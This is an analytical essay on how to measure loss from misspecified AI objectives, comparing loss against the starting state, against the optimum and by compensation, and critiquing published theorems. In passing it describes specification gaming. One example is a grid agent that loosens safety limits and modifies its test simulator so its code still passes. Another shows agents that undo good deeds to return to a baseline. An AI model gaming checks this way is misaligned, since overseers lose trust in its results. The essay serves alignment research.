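# Measuring the loss from a misspecified objective: against the status quo, against the optimum, and by compensation

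## A proxy objective, a starting state and a best outcome

A misspecified objective is a goal that differs from what the people who set it care about, usually because it leaves something out. People value many things, some of them hard to measure, and the goal they write down for a machine or an institution covers only a few. For example, schools that care about education track test scores, and governments that care about welfare track GDP. Economists call the resulting problem Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A related term in machine learning is reward hacking, where a system earns a high score on its written objective through behaviour its designers did not want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the mechanism in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables,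 optimizing it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a robot whose principal, the person it works for, gives it an incomplete objective. The paper gives conditions under which any incompleteness is "arbitrarily costly", so that optimization "eventually leads the principal to be arbitrarily worse off". "Arbitrarily" here means by more than any number one could name. "Costly" and "worse off" are harder to interpret because they compare the state after optimization with something else, which could be the state beforehand or the best state within reach. The loss could also be measured as the amount needed to compensate for what happened. These are different quantities. If an outcome improves on the starting state but falls short of the best one, the loss is negative by the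 first measure and positive by the second.

### The terms, in a department that counts papers

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth describes a university department that maximizes its number of papers. At first the policy improves the department's research. But the staff have limited time, and eventually they publish many variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

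An attribute is a feature of the world that people value, written as a number, such as how many papers the department publishes or how original they are. A state is the full list of these numbers. True utility, written u, is the function that ranks states by everything people value. It determines the trade-offs between attributes, such as how many extra papers would make up for a small drop in originality. Nobody in the department has to be able to write u down, and they would have little reason to count papers if they could.

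The proxy is the objective that the system maximizes, here the count alone. Originality and significance are unmentioned attributes, which contribute to true utility but are left out of the proxy.

The feasible states are those that the department can reach with the staff and hours it has. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell represent this limit by a cost function that rises with every attribute and cannot exceed zero, so once all the resources are in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lower bound, the lowest value it can physically take. Setting that bound at zero is a substantive assumption. A false finding that other people build on does harm, which is worse than having no significance, so the bound for significance may well be below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem depends on how low these bounds are.

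The starting state is the state of the world before optimization begins, such as the department on the day it adopted the count. It is the simplest version of the status quo. The optimum is the feasible state with the highest true utility. The proxy outcome is the feasible state that maximizes the proxy, which the department reaches if it fully maximizes the count. Neth assumes that only one state maximizes the proxy, and suggests looking at the worst one if there are several. The baseline is whichever state or policy we compare the proxy outcome with.

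A proxy can also be wrong even if it includes every attribute. Suppose true utility is a weighted sum of two attributes, and someone who does not know the weights maximizes the plain sum instead. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "tradeoff proxy" for a proxy that depends on every attribute but may trade them off at the wrong rate, and "subset proxy" for one that omits attributes. One of its examples is an automated restaurant manager whose objective rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some weightings of the two, the manager maximizes its objective by giving up satisfaction entirely and serving as many meals as possible. The terms above apply to both kinds of proxy, except that a tradeoff proxy has no unmentioned attributes.

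A real case resembles the paper-counting department. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that link a single factor to a health condition using NHANES, a public US health and nutrition survey. They found an average of four a year between 2014 and 2021, and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. They judged that the aim in some cases seemed to be to produce as many manuscripts as possible. Of 28 papers that each linked a factor to depression, only 13 still had a statistically significant result after Suchak and colleagues corrected for the number of hypotheses. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identifies 411 NHANES papers that study the same exposure and outcome as at least one other, including 12 from 2022 and 198 from 2024.

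These figures show that unmentioned attributes got worse, but they do not show that research as a whole did. A better-documented case suggests caution about assuming that it did. Australia distributed significant research funds on the basis of publication counts. Butler, in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, found that the country's share of a major citation index had grown by 25 percent in a decade, while its citation impact had slipped from sixth place among eleven OECD countries in 1988 to tenth in 1993. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, redid the analysis with longer time series and reached the opposite conclusion, that output and quality had both gone up. The dispute is about whether the policy left Australian research worse than before. Even if it did not, as the longer series indicates,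 some other funding rule might have done much better, and the shortfall from that rule would also be a loss, though of a different kind.

### Ten units and two starting points

A numerical example shows the difference between the two kinds of loss. Ten units of a resource can be split between a mentioned good x and an unmentioned good y. The feasible states are the pairs (x, y) with x + y at most 10 and neither good below 0. True utility is u = √x + √y, and the proxy is x.

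Because of the square roots, early units of a good add more to true utility than later ones. The first unit of x adds 1, and the tenth adds about 0.16. The best plan is therefore to use everything and split it evenly, which gives the optimum (5, 5), with u = 4.47. The proxy outcome is (10, 0), with u = 3.16, since any unit left in y could have gone into x instead.

Suppose the world could start in either of two states before the proxy is maximized. Start A is (8, 2), with u = 4.24. All ten units are in use, and the split favours x, though not disastrously. Maximizing the proxy from A moves the last two units from y to x, and true utility drops to 3.16. Start B is (2, 2), with u = 2.83. The split is even, but six units lie idle. The optimizer reaches the same state from B, (10, 0), so people there end up better off, with true utility rising from 2.83 to 3.16, even though the објective is badly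 misspecified.

The route from B is worth a look as well. If the optimizer begins with the idle units and puts all six into x, it reaches (8, 2), which is start A. True utility has then risen from 2.83 to 4.24. The remaining two units come out of y, and true utility falls back by 1.08. Someone who watched only the second stretch would report that optimization was doing harm, and someone who compared the end with the beginning would report a modest gain, and both would be right. (The route is not fixed by the set-up. An optimizer that drained y first would take true utility down before bringing it up, and would finish in the same place.)

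These results don't depend on the square roots. Neth uses an example in which true utility is x + y and the constraint is curved, 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of a good takes more resources than the last. The optimum is at about 3.32 of each, with true utility 6.64. Maximizing x alone leads to a corner with true utility of about 4.25. This is a loss for a world that began at (3, 3), with true utility 6, but a slight gain for one that began at (2, 2), with true utility 4. Whether people value each further unit less or need more resources to produce it, trading y for x raises true utility at first but eventually stops doing so.

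### Three readings of "arbitrarily costly"

Write s₀ for the starting state, s* for the optimum and p for the proxy outcome. The three readings are then:

- loss against the starting state: u(s₀) − u(p)
- loss against the optimum: u(s*) − u(p)
- compensation: the amount m of a stated good for which u(p with m units of the good added) = u(s₀)

The compensation, which economists know as the compensating variation, is a quantity of goods and not of utility. For the two losses in utility, the ten-unit example gives these values:

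| Start | u at the start | u at the proxy outcome | u at the optimum | Loss against the starting state | Loss against the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (8, 2) | 4.24 | 3.16 | 4.47 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| B = (2, 2) | 2.83 | 3.16 | 4.47 | −0.33 | 1.31 |

The loss against the optimum is 1.31 in both rows, because neither the optimum nor the proxy outcome depends on the starting state. The loss against the starting state changes sign between the rows. Because y cannot fall below zero, neither loss can exceed 1.31, whatever the starting state. For a loss to be arbitrarily large, something else in the set-up would have to vary, such as the lower bound on y.

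Neth calls the loss against the starting state "actual" proxy loss and the loss against the optimum "ideal" proxy loss. Ideal loss is never smaller than actual loss, because the starting state is feasible, since the world was in it, and the optimum is by definition at least as good as any feasible state. So u(s*) is at least u(s₀), and subtracting the same u(p) from both preserves the order. The gap between the two losses is u(s*) − u(s₀), the amount by which the world fell short of the optimum before optimization began. At A the gap is 0.23, so it matters little which loss one reports. At B it is 1.64, which is more than the ideal loss, so the actual loss is negative.

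The two numbers are useful for different decisions. A person at B who must either run this optimizer or leave things alone should run it, because the actual loss is negative (−0.33). If the same person could pay for a better objective, the ideal loss of 1.31 would show how much they could gain from it.

Both baselines are in current use, often under the single word "catastrophe". In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) count a system's performance as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold, which they set no higher than what they call contemporary value. Formally, contemporary value is the best expected result of a policy chosen without knowing the environment or the designer's preferences. They think of it as the value of the designer's starting point before any AI is at work. For a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software,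 it is the value of the grid as people run it now.

Cross and colleagues start instead from the best attainable value. They fix a level η below it and call an agent's value function η-catastrophic if optimizing it without limit is guaranteed to bring expected human value down to η or lower. The difference between the best attainable value and η is a loss against the optimum. They call this difference the maximum regret, but under their definition it is the minimum loss, because human value may fall below η.

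In the ten-unit example, the two definitions give different results for B. The proxy outcome is worth 3.16, more than the starting state's 2.83, so it is not a catastrophe at any threshold Marklund and colleagues would allow. Under Cross and colleagues' definition, the proxy x is η-catastrophic if η is 3.5, regardless of the starting state.

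## What the "arbitrarily costly" theorem proves

In the ten-unit example, the loss from maximizing x can never exceed 1.31 units of true utility, because y stops at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make the much stronger claim that any incompleteness in the objective is "arbitrarily costly". Whether they establish this depends on what stays fixed while the loss grows.

In their model, true utility and the cost function are continuous and rise strictly with every attribute, and the proxy rises strictly with every attribute it mentions. The robot moves the world from the starting state along a continuous path of feasible states. The only other assumption about this path is that proxy utility approaches its highest feasible value, so the robot may take a direct or indirect route at any speed.

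### Why unmentioned attributes end at their lower bounds

Theorem 1 says that if the path settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the path settles at a state p in which some unmentioned attribute k is still above its lower bound.
2. Lower k a little. Cost rises strictly with every attribute, so the new state costs less than p, and some resources are now free.
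3. Use them to raise a mentioned attribute j. Because cost is continuous, there is always some increase in j small enough to afford.
4. The proxy does not depend on k, and it rises with j, so the new state scores higher than p. But p was supposed to have the highest score, so there can be no such k.

In the ten-unit example, the state (8, 2) fails this test. Lowering y by one unit gives (8, 1), and adding the freed unit to x gives (9, 1). The same move is possible until y reaches zero.

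The argument does not use true utility. Neth points out that the theorem therefore also covers a proxy that people use only because it correlates with what they value, such as maximizing y when true utility is x. For the same reason, Theorem 1 alone does not establish any harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the result "may not even be suboptimal", since the best state might also have the unmentioned attributes at their lower bounds. The theorem also concerns only where the path ends. As Neth notes, it gives no rate of convergence, so reaching the end could take a long time.

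The proof depends mostly on the assumption in step 2 that lowering any attribute frees resources for the others. This is reasonable for originality in the paper-counting department, because original work takes time, but less reasonable for staff health. People who are ill write fewer papers, so a department that maximized its count would have some reason to keep them well, even though health is not in the proxy.

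### u-costliness and compactness

To say that the outcome is bad, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduce the term "u-costly". Their u is a number, a level of utility. To keep it apart from the true utility function u, call the level v. Optimization is then v-costly if true utility ends at v or below on every path along which the proxy approaches its maximum. (If the proxy only keeps returning to near its maximum, true utility need only keep returning to v or below.)

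Theorem 2 also needs the notion of a compact set, which in this setting is a set that contains its boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. The theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

- Compactness: for every level v, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and have true utility of at least v is compact.
- Costliness: for every level v, every incomplete proxy and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimization is v-costly if the lower bound of k is less than B.

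The set in the first condition is defined without the lower bounds. Its compactness therefore means that if people pushed the world far enough in any direction, even past those bounds, they would either run out of resources or end up below v.

Neth gives an example where this fails. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Trading a unit of x for a unit of y always raises true utility, because y is worth twice as much. If x can fall to −10, the proxy outcome is (−10, 15), with true utility 20, which is also the optimum. Lowering the bound on x would improve the outcome further. But a failure of compactness does not make every proxy safe. If the proxy is instead x, and y can fall to −10, the outcome is (15, −10), with true utility −5. Costliness is a claim about all incomplete proxies, so one harmless proxy refutes it.

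The proof that compactness implies costliness repeats the trade from Theorem 1 at a well-chosen state:

1. Choose a level v, a proxy and an unmentioned attribute k, and keep the lower bounds of the other attributes fixed. Call a state acceptable if it satisfies the cost constraint and those other lower bounds, and has true utility of at least v.
2. If no state is acceptable, every feasible state is already below v, and the proof is finished. Otherwise the acceptable states form a compact set, and a continuous function always has a maximum on such a set. So some acceptable state, a, has the highest proxy score of all the acceptable ones.
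3. From a, lower k slightly and spend the freed resources on a mentioned attribute. The proxy score goes up. The new state is feasible as long as the lower bound of k is less than the value k has at a.
4. There is now a feasible state that scores higher than every acceptable state. An optimizer that approaches the maximum of the proxy must eventually score higher than all of them too, so it must be in a state that is not acceptable. Since that state is feasible, its true utility is below v.

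B is the value of k at a. For the opposite direction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct, without compactness, a proxy and a path that maximizes it, along which true utility keeps returning to v or above.

### A different world for each level of harm

Theorem 2 introduces the level v before the number B, so B may depend on v. A worse outcome may require moving the lower bound further down. Neth also observes that the theorem keeps true utility and the cost function fixed and varies the lower bounds.

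Neth's curved example, with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, true utility x + y and proxy x, satisfies compactness. Its optimum stays at about (3.32, 3.32), with true utility 6.64, however far y is able to fall. The proxy outcome does not stay where it is:

| Lower bound of y | Proxy outcome | True utility | Loss against the starting state (2, 2) | Loss against the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | −0.25 | 2.40 |
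| −1 | (4.29, −1) | 3.29 | 0.71 | 3.36 |
| −10 | (4.32, −10) | −5.68 | 9.68 | 12.32 |
| −100 | (4.32, −100) | −95.68 | 99.68 | 102.32 |

Each row is a different world. Within a row, the optimizer can do nothing more once y reaches its lower bound, even with more computing power or time. The loss grows only from one row to the next. The trades also become increasingly lopsided. Between the last two rows, the optimizer gives up 90 units of y for about 0.00007 units of x, because x can never exceed 4.32 and the proxy leaves out y, so even a tiny gain in x raises the proxy's value.

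The loss in any fixed world is bounded. True utility rises with every attribute, and no attribute can fall below its lower bound, so true utility is never lower than its value when all the attributes are at their lower bounds. If x and y both have a lower bound of 0, that value is 0, and a world that starts at (2, 2), with true utility 4, cannot lose more than 4 under any proxy or optimizer.

The phrase "arbitrarily costly" suggests the opposite order, that of a single world in which, for every level v, enough optimization takes true utility to v or below. This would hold if y had no lower bound, because x would keep approaching 4.32 while y and true utility fell without limit. But the model gives every attribute a lower bound.

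In their introduction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the principal ends up arbitrarily worse off "starting from any initial state". This is correct if it means that, for any starting state and any amount of loss, some lower bound for y produces at least that loss. They go further in the caption of their diagram, where they say they prove that a single fixed proxy "reliably leads to the human actor losing utility, compared to the initial state". The first row of the table is a counterexample, because people who start at (2, 2) gain 0.25.

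The body of the paper is more careful. After the proof, it lists two "key criteria", compactness and a sufficiently low bound for at least one unmentioned attribute. The paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (June 2020), mentions only compactness as "the key criterion" when interpreting the theorem. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), includes the same theorem and also names compactness alone, and its abstract refers to "arbitrarily large losses of utility". All three versions include the condition on lower bounds in the formal statement. A summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research, puts that condition first: the outcome will be worse than not using the AI system if the minimum values are small enough and some further conditions hold.

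### The recommender example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. True utility is the sum of four attributes the designers care about: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because the user's attention is limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality, which is costly to measure. It omits diversity, which is also costly to measure, and well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. In their plot, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. They report that optimizing any pair of attributes eventually leads to a loss, and they attribute this to the example meeting the conditions of Theorem 2.

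The paper does not state the lower bounds or the starting state needed to calculate the loss, beyond saying that diversity and well-being start high. The supplement does not contain the example, and Hadfield-Menell repeats it without adding these numbers. Zero is a natural choice for the lower bounds. The optimum is then 5 of each attribute, with a true utility of 20. If the proxy is the plain sum of revenue and engagement quality, the optimizer takes both to about 7.07 and the other two attributes to zero, for a true utility of 14.1. The loss against the optimum is 5.9, the largest possible with this proxy. A proxy that sums three attributes would lead to a true utility of 17.3, and revenue alone would lead to 10.

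The loss against the starting state depends on where the system begins. Suppose it starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, which uses all the available attention and gives a true utility of 16. As the optimizer shifts attention to the mentioned attributes, true utility can climb to 20, when all four are equal, before it falls to 14.1, for a final loss of 1.9. This curve has the same shape as the published one. If the system starts less efficiently, with 0, 0, 6 and 6, true utility rises from 12 to 14.1.

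The example's loss against the optimum is 5.9 for any lower bounds of zero or less. The constraint squares each attribute, so a diversity of −3 takes up as much attention as a diversity of 3. Pushing diversity below zero would leave less attention for revenue, so the optimizer would stop at zero even if the lower bound were −1,000. The theorem requires a cost function that rises strictly with each attribute, but this one does so only where the attributes are zero or more. The example therefore satisfies compactness but not this assumption.

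A constraint like Neth's would fix it. Suppose we raise 2 to the power of each of the four attributes and require the results to sum to at most 32. The optimum is then 3 of each attribute, with a true utility of 12. Maximizing the sum of revenue and engagement quality gives a true utility of about 7.8 with lower bounds of 0, and about −12 with lower bounds of −10. Theorem 2 does hold for this version, and the lower bounds again determine the size of the loss.

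### Objections to the compactness condition

Neth argues that compactness is in one way too weak to explain why maximizing proxies does harm, since it can hold even when maximizing the proxy helps. For example, people who start at (2, 2) end up better off because y cannot go below zero.

Neth also argues that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every true utility function that is bounded below, meaning that it never falls below some fixed value. Suppose, for instance, that true utility is never less than 0. The condition requires the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and have a utility of at least 0 to be compact. But this set now contains every state that satisfies the constraint, including states with attributes as low as one likes, so it is unbounded and therefore not compact. People can surely be harmed by a bad proxy even if there is a limit to how bad things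 can get.

To illustrate, Neth passes x + y through a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which squeezes every number into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the order. The optimum is still (3.32, 3.32), and maximizing x still leads to the corner. With a lower bound of −10 for y, true utility is 0.003 at the proxy outcome and 0.999 at the optimum, so nearly everything of value is gone. Yet compactness fails, and Theorem 2 no longer guarantees anything about this case. (Neth shows that compactness survives affine rescaling, but this transformation is not affine.)

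How much the second objection matters depends on what the theorem is for. A theorem that concludes "arbitrarily costly" has to exclude true utility functions with a lowest value, because the loss can't exceed the distance from the top to the bottom. But if the theorem is meant to explain when proxies do harm, a condition that misses the sigmoid case is the wrong condition. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions should be rejected for independent reasons, since they cause trouble for decisions under uncertainty. Anyone who accepts those reasons can't use Theorem 2 at all.

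The referees at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, also had doubts about the paper. The first reviewer restated Theorem 1 in ordinary language as the claim that if moving in some direction always increases what can be gained in other directions, an optimal agent will move that way as far as it can. The reviewer restated Theorem 2 as the claim that moving arbitrarily far must reduce utility arbitrarily, unless it is possible to move arbitrarily far without doing so. The reviewer concluded that the agent does arbitrarily badly if there is "an arbitrarily poor area of the space", and warned that a quick reader could think more was happening than really was, and that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work". The meta-review recorded a concern that the conditions and results were "not very transparent".

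The restatement is fair, and it makes the dependence on lower bounds obvious, since a world whose attributes all have finite lower bounds contains no arbitrarily poor area. But it slightly understates the theorem, because a terrible region can exist without an optimizer going there. An optimizer of the true objective would avoid it, and an optimizer of the proxy y in Neth's linear example does no harm however low x can go. The proof adds that, given compactness, an incomplete proxy always rewards one more step out of the acceptable region, whichever attribute it leaves out.

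### What survives

Theorem 1 holds in any world that fits the model, whatever its lower bounds. Under Theorem 2, maximizing the proxy will take true utility below any given level if an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. Applying Theorem 2 to a particular case requires knowing how far that attribute can fall.

The proof shows how far the unmentioned attribute must be able to fall for optimizing the proxy to leave people worse off. The threshold is the attribute's value in the state that scores highest on the proxy among those at least as good as the starting state. In Neth's curved example, the proxy is x and the unmentioned attribute is y. People who start at (3, 3) have a true utility of 6, and the state with the most x that is at least as good is (4, 2), so they will lose if y can fall below 2. For people who start at (2, 2), the corresponding state is about (4.26, −0.26), so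 they will lose only if y can fall below about −0.26. The better the starting state, the less y has to fall before people lose. For those who start at (2, 2) to lose 100 units, y would have to be able to fall to about −100.

Neth proposes to assume directly that the starting state is better than any state in which a certain unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound. This condition, called Actual Balance, guarantees a loss against the starting state in a fixed world. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, guarantees a loss against the optimum, but neither condition makes the loss arbitrarily large.

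Some later work bounds the possible losses. Marklund and colleagues assume that true reward always lies between −1 and 1, so no loss can be greater than 2. In their model, simple or random behaviour is safe, but a highly capable agent does catastrophically badly unless its objective carries an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Unlike Theorem 2, this is a claim about optimizing harder. Cross and colleagues' results also apply only to bounded value functions. In one of their examples, a railway junction has two switches, and people value its four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with 0 for the setting that makes two trains crash. An agent that agrees with people about the other three settings but values the crash at 1 will choose the crash. The loss against the optimum is only 0.9, but that is the largest loss possible at that junction.

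People may also be able to raise the lower bounds without improving the proxy if, as Hadfield-Menell interprets them, the bounds are limits from outside the system, such as changes in users' behaviour or regulation. In Neth's curved example, a rule that kept y at 0 or above, where it could otherwise fall to −10, would raise true utility at the proxy outcome by 9.93 and lower the proxy score by only 0.07. Somebody would have to know that y matters and be able to measure it well enough to notice when it reaches zero.

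## Loss measured against the starting state

Neth's condition, Actual Balance, replaces the conditions of Theorem 2 with an assumption about the starting state. It holds if some unmentioned attribute k meets two requirements:

- In the starting state, k is above its lower bound.
- The starting state has a higher true utility than every feasible state in which k is at its lower bound.

Theorem 1 then implies a loss, because k is at its lower bound in the proxy outcome and the condition ranks every such state below the starting state. In the paper-counting department, Actual Balance holds if the department would be worse than it is now if its papers had no significance, however many it published.

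In the ten-unit example, y is the only unmentioned good, and the best state without any y is (10, 0), with a true utility of 3.16. Start A, (8, 2), has a true utility of 4.24, so it satisfies Actual Balance. Start B, (2, 2), has a true utility of only 2.83, so it fails the condition, and people there gain from the optimizer. A world that splits its resources evenly reaches 3.16 at (2.5, 2.5), so it satisfies the condition only if it already uses more than half of its ten units.

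With two goods, Actual Balance holds exactly when maximizing x does harm, so it adds little to a direct comparison of the two states. With more goods, it can fail even when maximizing x does harm. Suppose there is a third good z, true utility is √x + √y + √z, and the world starts at (2, 2, 2), with a true utility of 4.24. Maximizing x leads to (10, 0, 0), a loss of 1.08. But (5, 0, 5), which has no y, and (5, 5, 0), which has no z, are each worth 4.47, more than the start, so neither unmentioned good meets the second requirement. A weaker condition would be enough, namely that the start is better than every feasible state in which all the unmentioned attributes are at their lower bounds.

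Neth defends Actual Balance as a plausible description of our world, which may be far from optimal but is somewhat well-rounded, and where there is some reason for the way things are. Neth compares this to Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence before finding out why somebody put it up. The defence is more convincing for a working hospital than for a famine, where nearly everything is scarce and a crude objective such as "deliver more food" could leave people much better off. The condition is at least easy to apply, because it requires only a ranking of states and not an estimate of how much better the start is.

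### What would have happened otherwise

Neth acknowledges that in the model, only optimization changes the starting state, although natural disasters or hostile agents could also lower true utility. When other causes also change the world, "worse than the status quo" is ambiguous. Philosophers who write about harm distinguish a temporal comparison, of a person's situation before and after an event, from a counterfactual comparison, of the situation after the event with the one the person would otherwise have been in.

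Suppose a world starts at (3, 3), with a true utility of 3.46, and needs constant upkeep. Its people hand the upkeep to an optimizer whose proxy is x, and the optimizer moves the world to (10, 0). If the optimizer had taken over and done nothing, the world would have decayed to (2, 2). If the people had kept doing the upkeep themselves, they would have brought the world to (4, 4).

| Baseline | State | True utility | Loss at the proxy outcome |
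|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen starting state | (3, 3) | 3.46 | 0.30 |
| The system does nothing | (2, 2) | 2.83 | −0.33 |
| Default policy: people keep the job | (4, 4) | 4.00 | 0.84 |

The people deciding whether to hand over the upkeep need the last row, because (4, 4) is what they would give up. If they have already dismissed the staff and are deciding whether to switch the optimizer off, they need the middle row, which favours leaving it on. Nobody can choose the frozen starting state in a world that decays, but people can observe it, whereas they have to estimate the other two.

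If the world would have improved without the optimizer, measuring against the starting state makes the optimizer look too good. For example, if a world at (2, 2) would have grown to (3, 3) by itself, maximizing x yields a gain of 0.33 over the start but a loss of 0.30 against what would have happened. Measuring against what would have happened can also miss a loss. If a competitor would have run the same optimizer a day later, the measured loss is zero, even though this optimizer took all the y that people had.

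Research on side effects ran into the same ambiguity when it tried to make agents avoid unnecessary damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward that depends on how far the current state deviates from a baseline state. They compared three baselines in small grid worlds:

- Starting state: the world as it was when the agent began.
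- Inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- Stepwise inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action.

In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent only has to walk to a goal. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so it counts as a deviation from the starting state. With two of the three deviation measures tested, the agent took the sushi off the belt when the baseline was the starting state. It didn't do this with either inaction baseline, because the person would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing.

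In another environment, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Because the vase is broken in the inaction baseline, under several versions of the penalty the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and then put it back on the belt to return to that baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, and the stepwise baseline prevented it.

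Offsetting is a problem for the penalty, which counts deviations from the baseline whether or not they are improvements, but not for measuring loss, because a saved vase is a gain over inaction in true utility. Another example from Krakovna and colleagues does apply to measuring loss. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so a drive that ends with coffee all over the seats counts as a great success. A policy that follows the road would be a better baseline, but they note that such policies are hard to define without reference to the task.

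Two years later, much the same group recommended against the stepwise baseline in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). In their example, an agent has to open a door to leave for the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the stepwise baseline already includes the broken vase and gives the agent no reason to close the door. They recommend running the baseline policy from the beginning instead, which compares the result with a house where the door never opened. They intend the baseline to represent "what happens by default, rather than a safe course of action", and they leave the choice of default policy to future work.

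### Contemporary value, primordial value and the threshold between them

Marklund and colleagues use a default policy as their baseline. Contemporary value is the best expected result of an uninformed policy. This definition can describe a working energy grid, even though engineers know a great deal about grids, if the engineers are counted as part of the environment. The uninformed policy then belongs to the AI agent, which does nothing or acts at random while the engineers keep working. An outcome in this example is a whole future trajectory, so contemporary value also includes any improvement or decline that would happen without the agent. If the utility company had dismissed its engineers, an agent that did nothing would leave the grid unattended, and contemporary value would be much lower.

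Marklund and colleagues also define a lower reference point, the primordial value. It is the best expected true reward obtainable from an agent that knows the environment perfectly and maximizes a reward function carrying no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. They use the example of a humanoid robot to show why this value might be far below contemporary value. With random controls, the robot falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images would do everything in its power to produce high-scoring images, which might include rearranging the world.

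Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be close to 0, the middle of their reward scale, and contemporary value to be well above it. The catastrophe threshold can lie anywhere between contemporary value and the primordial term, which is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward such an agent obtains. If the threshold equals contemporary value, any expected loss against the default counts as a catastrophe. A lower threshold requires a larger loss.

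In their grid example, the agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Until a blackout happens, a before-and-after comparison of outages would show an improvement.

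### How many bits a safe objective needs

The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues gives a lower bound on how much information the proxy must carry about the true reward. Let t be the threshold and q the primordial term. The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent can bring it about if it tries, averaged over possible environments, and a is the highest attainability of any outcome. If the expected true reward is at least t, the proxy carries at least this many bits:

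(1/a) × [t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))]

The expression in square brackets is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that lands heads with probability q.

Suppose a is one in a million and q is 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the bracket is 2.33, so the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits. With a threshold of 0.05, the bracket is 0.06, so it needs about 60,000. If contemporary value is 0.5, a proxy with fewer than 2.3 million bits guarantees some loss relative to that value, and one with fewer than 60,000 guarantees a loss of more than 0.45.

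A simplified version of their special case shows where the two factors come from:

1. Each outcome is safe (reward 1) with probability 0.01 and otherwise unsafe (reward 0), independently of the others.
2. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups. The environment makes one group attainable, and the designer does not know which.
3. The agent finds out which group is attainable and picks the outcome in it with the highest proxy score.
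4. For this outcome to be safe half the time, the top-scoring outcomes across all the groups must be safe half the time on average. Raising the chance from 1 percent to 50 percent takes at least 2.33 bits per group.
5. Information about one group says nothing about the others, so the designer has to pay this price a million times.

2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph. If the designer conveys preferences by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice carries at most one bit, so the designer must make at least 2.3 million choices, which is laborious but feasible. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that a single safe outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer needs a contingency plan containing millions or billions of such outcomes.

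The bracket, however, grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. With a threshold of 0.5 and a primordial term of one in a billion, it is only 14 bits. For the bracket to reach a terabyte, the primordial term would need more than four trillion zeros after the decimal point. It could be that small if almost every possible trajectory were worthless and an arbitrary objective did no better than picking one at random. The size of the bound therefore depends heavily on how rare good outcomes are among the outcomes an arbitrary objective would select.

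The theorem also depends on several independence assumptions. The rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so an agent that learns a ten-hour blackout is bad learns nothing about an eleven-hour one. Marklund and colleagues name this as a limitation. They also assume that the true reward is independent of what is attainable, and that the designer's knowledge of the environment does not influence the proxy. Without the last assumption, a designer in the special case who knew which group was attainable could ignore the rest, and the bound would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.33.

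A second theorem allows some generalization by grouping outcomes into cells, with the same reward for every outcome in a cell and independent rewards across cells. The bound keeps its form, but a is now the highest attainability of any cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, in which case a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome in it.

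But the number of cells limits how large the factor 1/a can be. Whatever the agent does, the outcome falls into some cell, so the attainabilities of all the cells add up to at least 1. With a hundred cells, at least one has an attainability of 1 percent or more, and 1/a is at most 100. A factor of a million requires at least a million kinds of outcome whose values are unrelated. If human preferences have far fewer independent parts, the bound is much smaller.

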